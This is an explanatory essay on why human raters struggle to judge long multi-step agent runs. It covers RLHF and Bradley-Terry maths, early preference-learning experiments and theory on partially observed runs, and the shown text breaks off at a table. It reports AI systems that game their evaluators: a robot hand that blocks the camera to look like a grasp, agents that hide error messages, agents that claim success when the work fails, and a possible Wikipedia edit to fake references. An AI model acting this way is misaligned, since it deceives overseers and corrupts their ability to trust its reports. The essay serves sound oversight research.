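# Why human raters cannot reliably judge long multi-step agent trajectories

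## What a human rater is asked to judge when an agent works for hours

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes to make highly rewarded actions more likely. In a board game, the rules determine the reward. Nobody can write down such a rule for a helpful answer or a good summary, so developers ask people which of two attempts is better and train the system on their choices. The method became famous with ChatGPT, whose output was usually a few paragraphs that a person could read in full before judging.

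An agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files or click through websites, one action after another, until it stops and reports a result, which can take many hours. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines of code in 14 hours. Epoch thinks the same job would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI help. A rater, a person whose judgement of a model's behaviour is used in training or evaluation, cannot read through work of that size the way they would read two paragraphs.

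### Learning from comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots without access to the real reward. Developers later applied the method to language models. People first compare outputs in pairs and pick the better one. Developers then train a second network, called a reward model, to give each output a single score, with higher scores for the outputs people preferred. Finally, they train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. They usually penalize the model for drifting far from its starting point because it can otherwise exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving (Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

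OpenAI used this method for WebGPT, a model that searched the web before answering, and then for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. InstructGPT's reward model learned from comparisons on about 33,000 prompts, and the last step used about 31,000 more, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for predicting the winner of a contest, connects the choices to the scores:

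P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two outputs, and σ turns their difference into a probability. If the scores are 2 and 1, the difference is 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 / 1.37 is 0.73, so the formula predicts that raters will choose a in 73 comparisons out of 100. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 0.73. Comparisons therefore determine only how far apart two outputs are, not how good either one is, and a rater who compares two failed attempts still picks a winner.

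Fitting the reward model means adjusting the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the model. In the example, a vote for a pushes the two scores apart with a strength of 0.27 (one minus 0.73), while a vote for b pulls them together with a strength of 0.73. If a is the better of the two, a mistaken vote moves the scores more than a correct one, and the data doesn't show that it was mistaken.

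Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the right choice. This lowers the 0.73 to 0.71 and caps every prediction at 0.95. The assumption covers slips, which average out over many comparisons, but not a fault that every rater misses because nothing on the screen shows it.

### Runs, records and verdicts

The rater is asked to judge the agent's trajectory, or run, which is everything that happens on one task from instruction to end, including the agent's reasoning, its actions and the environment's responses. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for automatic judges of agents that operate computers, represents a run as an instruction followed by a series of steps, each with a screenshot, the agent's thought and its action. A person can inspect only the trace, the written or visual record of the run. Many writers use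 "trajectory" and "trace" as synonyms, but a trace can omit part of what happened. For example, if a command deletes a file and prints nothing, the trace may not show the deletion.

The agent's account of its work can also differ from the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by announcing a booking, but has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database. An outcome judgement is about whether the agent accomplished the task, while a step judgement is about which steps were right or wrong, or where a failure began.

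*CUARewardBench* (2025), another benchmark for computer-operating agents, collects verdicts on whole runs and on individual steps separately, since a successful run can contain bad steps and a failed run can contain good ones. It counts a step as wrong if it lowered the chance of eventual success. This is hard to judge, because a rater sees one run and has to estimate how other continuations would have gone.

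Benchmarks differ on whether an agent can succeed despite side effects, which are changes it made that the task did not call for. In *AgentRewardBench* (2025), which covers agents that use websites, experts flag an agent that buys several irrelevant products when the user wanted one, but they record this separately from success. *CUARewardBench* counts a run as successful only if it has no harmful side effects. Raters who follow their instructions correctly could therefore pass the same shopping run under one benchmark and fail it under the other.

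A program can sometimes judge the outcome instead, for example by running tests or inspecting the final state of a database. A reward computed this way is called an environment-verified reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes how such checks replace human comparisons and make the reward model unnecessary. This matters because training uses a great many rollouts (single attempts at a task), with several for each task, and every rollout needs a reward.

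Programs that check an agent's work also make mistakes. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better, but the check marked the attempt as a failure. *CUARewardBench* uses human verdicts in an effort to get more reliable and accurate labels, even though OSWorld, the test environment it draws on, comes with scripts that check success.

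### Agreement and correctness

A verdict is reliable if different raters, or the same rater twice, would give it, and valid if it is correct. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that two reasonable raters may disagree, which is a reliability problem, and that a rater may reward a wrong answer for sounding confident, which is a validity problem. If all the raters share this bias, they will agree on the wrong verdict.

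A plain count of agreements overstates reliability, since two people who guess will also agree some of the time. The usual correction is a statistic called kappa. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 runs:

| | Rater B: accomplished | Rater B: not accomplished |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: accomplished | 70 | 10 |
| Rater A: not accomplished | 10 | 10 |

The two raters agree on 80 of the 100 runs. But each passes 80 of them, and two people passing runs at random at that rate would agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

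This version, Cohen's kappa, is for two raters, and Fleiss' kappa is for three or more. Fleiss' kappa takes the share of rater pairs that agree on each run (one in three if three raters split two to one), averages it over all runs, and estimates chance agreement from how common each verdict is overall.

Kappa depends on how often the raters pass runs, so values from studies with different success rates are not directly comparable. If both raters had passed only half the runs, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. Statisticians also disagree about how to estimate chance agreement, and *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* mentions recent criticism of Cohen's method. The labels often attached to kappa, such as "fair" for 0.2 to 0.4 and "substantial" for 0.6 to 0.8, are arbitrary, as their inventors admitted.

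Agreement between raters does not establish validity. If later tests showed that 30 of the 70 runs both raters passed do not work, the kappa between the raters would still be 0.375. Measuring validity requires a source of truth other than the raters. *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment*, a study of a questionnaire for child-care centres, compared the answers with direct observation and documents. For the middle half of the questions, kappa against that evidence was between 0.08 and 0.34. Benchmarks of agent runs often have no comparable evidence because they treat the raters' consensus as the truth.

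### Three hours in a repository

Suppose a company that runs a billing service asks a coding agent to add a feature that exports invoices as spreadsheets. The agent works in the project's code repository for three hours, then reports that the feature is done and all tests pass. A rater must then decide whether this is true.

The case is invented, but requests of this length are common in testing. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gave nine leading models coding requests with budgets of two to four hours each and graded the results largely with tests that the agents could not see. When an agent reported completion and named no shortcoming, the work still failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all requests, so the final message is only a weak sign of whether the work succeeded. The failure rate for such reports ranged from 26% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 82% for Grok 4.7. Everyday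 work probably fails less often, because these requests are hard and the grading is strict (on most of them, one failed check fails the whole request).

A rater who can't judge the work from the message can read the trace. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) logged 1,300 coding runs with time limits of two to ten hours. The median run used 7.6 million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Most of that is repetition, because the software around the model feeds it the accumulated history again at every call. The models wrote only about 0.5% of all the tokens, but that still averages 148,000 tokens a run, roughly the length of a thick novel, before the rater opens any files or looks at the command output.

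Reading helps only a rater who knows what correct work looks like. For the invoice export, that means knowing how the company rounds tax and which employees may see which customers. In one run that Zeng and colleagues describe, an agent building a mail system violated the published standard by reversing the order of a command's arguments to match a test it had written itself. Because the code and the test agreed, a rater would have needed the standard to see the fault.

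The rater also has to run the software, which can pass all its tests and still be faulty. Another agent in the same benchmark wrote a page-layout engine that passed every public test but got the size of certain boxes wrong. The public set had 2 tests of that feature, and the hidden set had 22. This is a silent defect, a fault that triggers no visible error and passes the available checks. To find one, the rater has to build the program and write new tests.

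The rater also has to compare the program's old and new behaviour in areas the task didn't cover. One agent upgraded a software library without being asked, and the upgrade changed how the application routed two web requests. In another run, the agent made the same upgrade but compared the result with the original application, noticed the difference and undid it.

Some results of an agent's work appear only after the rater has to judge it. The export may work on test data but fail at the end of the month for a customer with 200,000 invoices, or it may work for a year and then prove impossible to extend. Zeng and colleagues provide limited evidence of this, because each of their later requests starts from the code the agent left behind. Requests passed 70.2% of the time after a success and 14.1% of the time after a failure. Part of the gap must come from tasks that are hard and models that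 are weak throughout, and most of the graders also retest old behaviour. But a rater who looked only at the first request would not have seen the later failures.

The difficulties in this example come down to six limits on human judgement of long runs:

- Cost: a careful verdict takes a long stretch of somebody's paid time, and training needs many verdicts.
- Expertise: the rater must know the field, and often the particular project, well enough to recognise a plausible error.
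- Attention: traces are long and monotonous. One run in *SWE-Marathon* contains 877 identical tool calls in a row, and an important line may stand anywhere among such stretches.
- Unreadable traces: the record may leave out the reasoning behind an action, or give it in a form that a person cannot follow.
- Hidden side effects: the agent may have changed something that the trace does not show.
- Late outcomes: the evidence that would decide the verdict may not exist yet.

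Spending more on rater hours, better-qualified raters and second readers can ease the first three. It helps much less with the other three, where the evidence is missing from the record or doesn't exist yet, so even excellent raters could agree on a run and all be wrong.

How badly people fail at this task is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between judging outcomes and judging steps. A second question is how much that failure explains the move from human comparisons to environment-verified rewards. Poor human judgement would be a good reason for the move, but cost is an older, rival explanation. In 2017, when raters needed only seconds to judge each clip, Christiano and colleagues already called it "prohibitively expensive" to have people supply the reward directly for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Their reward model was one way to avoid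 that expense. Automatic checks are another, and they would have appealed to developers even if raters never made mistakes.

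## What raters were shown in the first human-feedback experiments

In the early experiments with human feedback, between 2017 and 2021, researchers at OpenAI, at first together with DeepMind, trained models on people's comparisons of simulated robots, video games, summaries and answers to questions. They kept each rater's task small, for reasons they explained in their papers, and no rater had to judge anything like the three-hour invoice job. The models are obsolete, but the papers record what the designers of the method expected of raters before agents worked for hours.

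### Clips of one or two seconds

Christiano and colleagues showed raters two video clips at a time, each one to two seconds long. The rater picked the clip in which better things happened, declared a tie, or clicked "can't tell". The researchers dropped the pairs marked "can't tell". Raters took three to five seconds on average to answer. A simulated robot learned its task from 700 answers and an Atari agent from 5,500. Raters spent between fifteen minutes and five hours on most tasks and saw less than 1% of what the agent did.

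Christiano and colleagues chose short clips to make the best use of raters' time. They found that the reward model learned more from a longer clip than from a shorter one, but less per frame. Very short clips also wasted raters' time, because raters needed a while just to understand the situation. Past a certain length, the time raters took to decide grew linearly with the length of the clip, and the researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which this held. Earlier studies had asked people to compare whole trajectories on much simpler tasks. Christiano and colleagues collected about 100 times as many comparisons as those studies, using less than ten times the human time.

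That argument is about efficiency and doesn't imply that people judge longer clips badly. In the Atari games, clips were often easier to compare than single frames because they gave more context.

A clip can stand in for a whole run only under an assumption about rewards. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry formula and defined the score of a clip as the sum of the rewards for its individual moments:

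r(clip) = r(o₁, a₁) + r(o₂, a₂) + … + r(oₖ, aₖ)

Here o is what the agent observed at a given moment, a is the action it took, and k is the number of moments, which was 25 for an Atari clip. Once trained, the reward model could score every moment of every run, including those nobody had watched. This works if whatever makes a moment good or bad shows in the moment itself, as when the player loses the ball in Breakout. It doesn't work when an agent deletes a file that the user had asked it two hours earlier to keep. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" notes that a reward could depend on the whole sequence of observations, but in its Atari experiments the reward depended only on the last four.

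The instructions required raters to judge only what happened in the clip and ignore how the agent had reached that situation, even if one player had more lives left than the other.

Each of these tasks had a true score, which the researchers could hide from the agent and use to check the human answers. For comparison, they trained other agents on flawless answers computed from that score. On the robot tasks, human answers typically ranged from half as useful as flawless ones to equally useful. On most of the games, agents trained on human answers did about as well as agents trained on the same number of flawless answers, or slightly worse. Each human result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but people evidently judged these clips well enough for their answers to be used in training.

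The method had problems when clips didn't show raters something important. The agent trained with human feedback never learned to beat the first level of the game Qbert, and the authors suspected that short clips of it are confusing. They also changed the robots' goal to fit what raters could observe, removing a penalty for large motor forces from the true scores because a person watching a video can't see forces.

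### The robot hand

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the company's announcement of this work, describes a failure that isn't in the paper. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on the video. The raters' choices rewarded a hand that looked right from one angle, so the robot could learn this without a plan to deceive anyone.

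The video lacked the depth information raters needed to judge correctly, so additional raters could easily have agreed on the same wrong answer. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters estimate depth. That fix depended on somebody noticing the fault, which is much easier with one hand and one object than with a repository full of code. The announcement doesn't report how often the raters were fooled, so the case is evidence that such a failure can happen, but it gives little indication of how common it was.

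The same announcement shows why the approach was attractive. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 answers, which took a person less than an hour to give. The team also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which produced a less elegant backflip. People recognise a good backflip at once, even if they can't write down what makes it good.

### Agreement on short summaries

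Raters had more to disagree about when they judged text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked people to choose the best of four short texts. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They agreed with their hired raters 46% of the time on summaries of Reddit posts, and 38% of the time on which continuation of a story had the most positive tone.

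The summarising models learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Raters preferred these copies even to summaries written by people, perhaps because some raters checked accuracy quickly by looking for copied text. Ziegler and colleagues warned that if the same raters both train and test a model, a good result doesn't show that their judgments capture what matters.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues tried to bring raters' judgments closer to their own. Raters compared two summaries of a Reddit post. The post was at most 512 tokens long, and each summary was shorter than about 50. The researchers gave raters paid training, discussed difficult cases with them in a chat room, and dismissed the weakest performers. Before reading the post, each rater wrote down what the summaries seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that someone who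 already knew the post might miss.

| Who agreed with whom | Agreement (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|
| Raters with each other, training data | 72% |
| Raters with each other, main evaluation | 73% |
| Researchers with each other | 73% |
| Raters with researchers, on the same type of pair as the row above | 77% |

Correcting for chance makes the two studies roughly comparable. If guesses spread evenly over the options, the researchers' 60% agreement with each other on four options becomes 0.47 on a kappa-like scale, and their 73% on two options becomes 0.46, so they agreed about as much in both studies. Agreement between raters and researchers on Reddit summaries rose from 0.28 to 0.54. Better training and supervision probably explain much of that gain, although the summaries differed too.

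Some of the disagreement was about priorities. For a post by a woman anxious about shopping for a wedding dress, four raters chose a summary that misstated one of her doubts, and three chose one that was accurate but missed the general point. Talking through comparisons greatly increased agreement among the researchers, to about 95%. Taking the majority vote of three raters also raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Stiennon and colleagues still collected only one verdict for most pairs of summaries so that they could cover more pairs.

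The researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time when comparing an early model's summary with a human one, but only about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same model after reinforcement learning. Raters comparing agent runs would often face the second, harder kind of comparison, since training typically produces several attempts by one model at the same task.

These figures are a baseline for a task far easier than reading an agent's run. The rater could read all the material in a few minutes, needed no special expertise and had no software to test. The models in an average *SWE-Marathon* run wrote almost 300 times as many tokens as the longest of these posts contains. Agreement on longer work could still be higher than 73%. Whether an invoice export rounds tax correctly has a right answer, so two competent testers might agree on it more often than two readers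 agree on which summary is better.

### Answers without the browsing

*WebGPT* came closer to a modern agent. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave a language model a text-only web browser and questions taken mostly from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The model could search, follow links, scroll and quote passages, taking up to 100 actions before writing an answer of about a paragraph. The researchers collected 6,209 demonstrations, in which people used the browser themselves, and 21,548 comparisons between the model's answers. Raters judged the answers together with the quoted passages, but not the browsing.

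The model had to quote its sources because raters couldn't reliably check its claims otherwise. Claims can be technical, subjective or vague, and Nakano and colleagues wanted to spare raters "a difficult and subjective process of independent research". Judging whether a passage supports a claim is easier than judging whether the claim is true. Clear rules for judging support are also easier to write, which improves agreement between raters. Raters counted a claim as supported if a reliable source backed it or if it was common knowledge.

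The full comparison had seven steps:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or should not be answered.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate the trustworthiness of the references it relies on.
4. Mark how well supported and how relevant each claim is.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the second answer.
6. Compare the answers on unsupported and irrelevant information, useful information, and coherence.
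7. Give an overall verdict on a five-point scale.

The team trained only on the overall verdict. They also tried using some of the other ratings, but these didn't improve the reward model's accuracy much. For most of the project, raters had to complete every step on only a tenth of the comparisons and could skip to the overall verdict on the rest.

Comparisons took about ten minutes each on average, or roughly 3,600 hours for the whole set. Most raters had a university degree. They agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one person chose a tie and the other had a preference. Agreement was about the same for the Reddit summaries, so the extra time, education and structure kept it steady on harder material.

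Agreement about whether an answer is supported doesn't establish that it is true. The WebGPT paper acknowledges that its procedure rewarded a model for picking one-sided references that raters would find convincing. It also reports that raters had trouble spotting subtle false statements, so the paper doesn't directly test whether WebGPT made fewer such errors than GPT-3, the model it was built on.

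The WebGPT paper also identified a risk in browsing. A model that could fill in web forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference, and reinforcement learning would probably encourage this if the model ever happened to do it. A rater who saw only the quoted passage would have had no reason to object. WebGPT couldn't edit pages because its browser only let it run searches and follow existing links. The invoice agent has no such protection, since its job is to change files.

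Reinforcement learning added less than a simpler method. Raters preferred the reinforcement-trained model's answers to those of the imitation model, which had learned only from demonstrations, 58% of the time. When the imitation model instead wrote 64 answers and the reward model picked the best, raters preferred the result 68% of the time. Mistaken verdicts alone can't explain the gap, because both methods used the same reward model. Nakano and colleagues suggested several other reasons:

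- Writing 64 answers uses more computing power.
- The model can visit many more websites, and the choice among answers comes with hindsight.
- The reward model had learned mainly from answers by the imitation model and by best-of-many selection, so reinforcement learning may have exploited its weaknesses more easily.
- Reinforcement learning needs careful tuning, and picking the best answer doesn't.

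The reward also came only once, at the end of a run. Raters never said which searches had helped, so no one could tell from their verdicts whether a run had been lucky or well conducted.

### Books in pieces

Nakano and colleagues considered splitting their comparisons into much simpler tasks, but didn't expect that to be straightforward. Another OpenAI team did this for book summaries. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) explains that judging a summary of a whole book directly requires reading the book, which took the team's raters more than 12 hours on average.

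In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used a program to cut each book into about 200 passages of some 600 tokens. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. Raters compared two summaries of the same input at any level. They took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage and 1.5 minutes to make each comparison, and they usually made three comparisons per passage to save reading time. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues estimated that reading and summarising a whole book takes over 50 times as long as one of these small tasks.

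Above the lowest level, the input was the model's own earlier summaries, and raters judged the new summary against those without consulting the book. Raters one level up therefore treated a mistake at the bottom as correct. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a proposal of marriage. A rater at the next level would have marked down a summary that got this right. The researchers would have liked raters to check the original text when the input was confusing, but this would have complicated the project and didn't suit models that could read only short inputs.

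Some information is lost even if raters judge every small piece correctly. Wu and colleagues give the examples of a mystery in which an early detail turns out to matter only at the end, and a growing resentment that shows in hints too minor for any chapter summary. The same happens in long coding runs, where a change in the first hour may be harmless until the agent relies on it in the third. Raters scored whole-book summaries lower than the summaries at any single level, because errors accumulated from one level to the next. Raters also agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent.

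For the final test, the team had two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rate summaries of the whole book. Slightly over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, but its average score was well below that of summaries written by people. The two readers agreed on which model summaries were better nearly 80% of the time.

This last figure suggests that length alone does not make raters disagree. People who had read an entire book agreed at least as often as people who had read a Reddit post. The summaries came from models of very different quality, which may have made many of the choices easy, and novels, unlike most agent traces, are written for human readers. Still, the result suggests that raters can handle long material if they are paid for the reading time and the text is readable.

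### Time and ability

The designers' concerns changed as the tasks grew. In 2017, the main concern was how much human time feedback took. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing, and concluded that there was little left to gain by asking for fewer answers. By 2021, Nakano and colleagues were worried about what raters could judge at all. OpenAI expected informed evaluation to become harder as models took on more complex tasks, and subtle problems to become harder to detect.

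The designers responded by training raters more thoroughly, supplying references and writing procedures, which kept human judgement in place, whereas a later response was to move to automatic checks. The designers treated people as good judges of small, well-prepared material and tried to turn larger tasks into such material.

The five papers aren't independent of one another. Paul Christiano is an author of four of them, and the WebGPT team thanks him and Beth Barnes for suggesting the project. None of the papers reports an experiment in which some raters judge a whole run and others judge only an extract of it, which would show how much the small tasks mattered. WebGPT would have been a good place to try this, because its runs had at most 100 actions and its team praised the system for letting people inspect the entire browsing process.

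## What theory predicts about partly observed runs and about comparisons

Two papers that followed the early experiments show mathematically how training on human comparisons can go wrong. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers raters who judge sensibly but can't see everything the agent did. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025), raters see everything and make no mistakes, but can only say which of two attempts is better.

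### The return as it looks to the rater

Lang and colleagues describe a run as a sequence of states. A state is the full condition of the agent's environment at one moment, for example the contents of every file on a computer. Each state has a reward, and the sum of these rewards is the run's true return, G. The rater sees only an observation of each state, such as the lines a command adds to a log. The observations together make up the trace.

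Different runs can leave the same trace, so the rater has to guess what happened. The belief B(s | o) is the probability that the rater gives to run s after seeing trace o. If run s leaves the trace O(s), its apparent return is the average return of all the runs it might have been, weighted by that belief:

G_obs(s) = sum over all runs s′ of B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

The rater chooses between two runs by the Bradley-Terry formula, with apparent returns in place of true ones:

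P(s preferred to t) = σ(β × (G_obs(s) − G_obs(t)))

The number β measures how consistently the rater picks the run that looks better. At 0 the rater is guessing, and at very high values the rater almost never picks the other run.

Ordinary RLHF fits its scores as if the rater had seen the whole run. If β is 1 and a rater prefers s to t 98 times in 100, the apparent returns must differ by about 4 points, and the method treats this as a difference in true return. With unlimited comparisons it learns G_obs exactly, apart from a constant that doesn't affect training. Reinforcement learning then trains the agent to maximize average G_obs. In this model the agent sees the states themselves, so it can learn actions that raise the apparent return without raising the true one. More comparisons don't help, because they only make the estimate of G_obs more precise.

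The derivation assumes that observations are deterministic, meaning that the same state always produces the same observation.

### An installation that fails silently

The paper's main example is an agent that installs software on a user's computer. The agent can make its command discard error messages, so a failure leaves nothing in the log. The invoice agent could similarly write code that catches an error and continues without reporting it.

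The following numbers are an illustration based on that example. Two installations fail, and each is truly worth −5. One prints an error, so the rater sees what happened and values it at −5. The other hides its error. A rater who finds nothing in the log thinks with probability 0.8 that the agent changed nothing, which is worth 0, and with probability 0.2 that an installation failed silently:

G_obs(hidden failure) = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−5) = −1

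The hidden failure looks 4 points better, so with β = 1 the rater prefers it with probability σ(4), or about 0.98. A more suspicious rater who thinks a hidden failure is 90% likely still values the silent log at −4.5 and prefers it 62% of the time.

Hiding the error does no extra harm here, because both failures are worth −5. Lang and colleagues add a penalty r for a hidden failure, which makes it worth −5 − r. If the rater gives probability p to a hidden failure, the silent log looks worth −p(5 + r). Training then favours hiding whenever p is below 5/(5 + r). With a penalty of 1, it favours hiding unless the rater is more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure.

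### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two ways in which this kind of training can go wrong. They start from two errors a rater can make about a run. The overestimation error is the amount by which the apparent return exceeds the true one, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short. Averaging each over all the runs that a policy (a way of behaving) produces allows a comparison between policies:

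- **Deceptive inflation:** compared with a reference policy, the agent's policy causes more overestimation and looks better to the rater.
- **Overjustification:** compared with a reference policy, the agent's policy causes less underestimation but is truly worth less. The agent gives up real value to correct a bad impression.

The paper illustrates overjustification with a doctoral student who meets an advisor for one hour a week. The student spends the whole hour explaining last week's work, when fifteen minutes would be enough, and leaves no time to plan the next steps. The advisor learns more about the work, but the meeting is less useful. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

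Their main result, Theorem 4.5, applies when observations are deterministic, the policy that RLHF selects is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy does not also have the highest apparent return. The selected policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly optimal one.

The proof starts from the fact that the selected policy looks better than the optimal one but is worth less. The gap between apparent and true return must therefore be larger for the selected policy. On average, that gap equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the selected policy must have more overestimation, which is deceptive inflation, or less underestimation, which is overjustification, or both. The theorem shows what form a failure must take, but not whether training will fail or how badly.

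The full version of the installation example can produce either failure. The agent first installs a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and then decides whether to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics processors. Success adds 10 points, a visible failure subtracts 5 and a hidden failure subtracts 6. The table applies the paper's formulas to two settings that Lang and colleagues simulated. In the first, the installation succeeds 50% of the time and the rater's suspicion is 50%. In the second, it succeeds 10% of the time and the suspicion is 90%.

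| After the driver, the agent | True value (50% success) | Apparent value (50% suspicion) | True value (10% success) | Apparent value (90% suspicion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When the installation has even odds of success, training selects the policy that hides errors, although logging them is worth half a point more. When the odds are poor, the agent should stop after installing the driver. But a suspicious rater takes the resulting silence for a hidden failure and rates stopping lowest. Training therefore selects the policy of attempting the installation, even though it fails nine times in ten, because the error message shows the rater that the agent hid nothing.

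More suspicion helps when the installation is likely enough to succeed. With a 50% chance of success and 90% suspicion, hiding errors would look worth 3.3 and logging them 3.5, so training would select the truly better policy. When the chance of success is below one in three, more suspicion only replaces one fault with the other, and no level of it leads training to select stopping. This is because stopping always leaves the ambiguous log, while an attempt that hides its errors leaves it only on failure.

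In another example from the paper, a successful installation prints nothing unless the agent asks for a long log, which the user would rather not read. Suppose the installation has a 50% chance of success and the long log carries a penalty of 1. A rater who sees no output and puts the probability of success above 0.3 teaches the agent to skip the installation. A rater below that threshold teaches it to print the long log. Training never selects the quiet installation the user wanted. People who read agents' reports may recognise both the skipped work and the pages of unrequested output.

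Better judgement by the rater can't always solve the problem. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which no pattern of answers from raters leads the agent to the best action. There are three possible outcomes, two of which look identical. The best action aims for the better of these two but occasionally leads to the third, which looks different. If raters reward the shared appearance, the agent chooses the action that always leads to the worse of the two, and if they punish it, the agent goes for the third outcome.

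The one exception, which the paper calls unrealistic, is a rater who knows the agent's policy exactly and reasons perfectly about the environment. This rater would be right on average even without seeing anything, because they would know how often the agent's silence conceals a failure. An ordinary rater's belief about this may be accurate before training, but training can then make concealment more common without the rater noticing.

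### Correcting for what the rater could not see

As a remedy, Lang and colleagues propose including the rater's limited view in the learning method. If developers know what the rater believes after each trace, they can credit the rater's answer to the runs the rater had in mind instead of the run that took place. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, explain the idea with OpenAI's robot hand. If a rater approved because they believed the hand had grasped the ball, the method should reward grasping.

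Even if we know the rater's beliefs exactly, we may not be able to recover the true return from their comparisons. Some changes to the true return leave all the rater's answers unchanged, so no amount of comparison data can rule them out. Lang and colleagues call this set of changes the ambiguity. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. If the rater thinks the two cases equally likely, we can learn only the average value of the two from the rater's answers. A learned reward could add 100 points to success with error messages off, subtract 100 from success with them on, and still fit all the answers. An agent trained on that reward would switch the messages off.

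The ambiguity disappears in the example with the long log because rewards belong to individual states, and the traces that the rater can interpret with certainty contain enough of those states to determine the values of the rest.

Lang and colleagues tested the corrected method on four settings of the two examples, using a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary training chose the wrong behaviour in all four. The corrected method chose the right behaviour in three, though they attribute one of those to luck because ambiguity remained. They also prove that, without ambiguity, small errors about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the learned return.

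Nobody has such a description of a real person's beliefs, which would need a probability for every possible history of a computer. Lang and Forré consider that unrealistic and instead describe beliefs about features, such as whether the program works. Their version also covers a rater who sees the whole run but lacks the skill to judge it, such as someone who can't check a proof. The ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs vary in as many independent ways as the features can. A rater who always assumes code is correct when its tests pass doesn't meet this condition, so their answers can't show how much they value correctness apart from passing tests. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to represent raters' beliefs, but their paper is purely theoretical.

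Lang and colleagues mention two other options. Developers could combine a few expensive judgements from raters who see everything with many cheap ones from raters who don't. Raters could also question the agent about what happened, which would require some way to know that its answers reflect what it has observed.

### Perfect comparisons that favour the wrong strategy

Zhao and colleagues remove all these difficulties by assuming a rater who knows the true value of every attempt, makes no errors and answers as many questions as the developers like. The only restriction is that the rater ranks attempts at the same task and does not score them.

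Zhao and colleagues assume that a model learns a stock of strategies during its initial training on text, and that later training teaches it which one to use for which task. The model sorts tasks into internal categories and treats every task in a category the same way. There are far more tasks than categories or strategies, so a category contains many tasks that the model can't tell apart. Researchers still debate whether later training only selects among existing abilities, but Zhao and colleagues cite several experiments suggesting it does.

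This setting resembles an election. Each task is a voter, each strategy is a candidate, and each category is an electoral district whose voters all get the same winner. A ballot ranks the candidates but doesn't record how strongly the voter prefers one to another, so a task where the wrong strategy is slightly worse counts as much as one where it is disastrous. Standard RLHF corresponds to a voting rule called the Borda count, which gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it.

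An invented example shows the difficulty. An agent can work tersely or carefully on ten tasks that look alike at the start, two of which contain a trap:

| Strategy | Value on eight ordinary tasks | Value on two tasks with a trap | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

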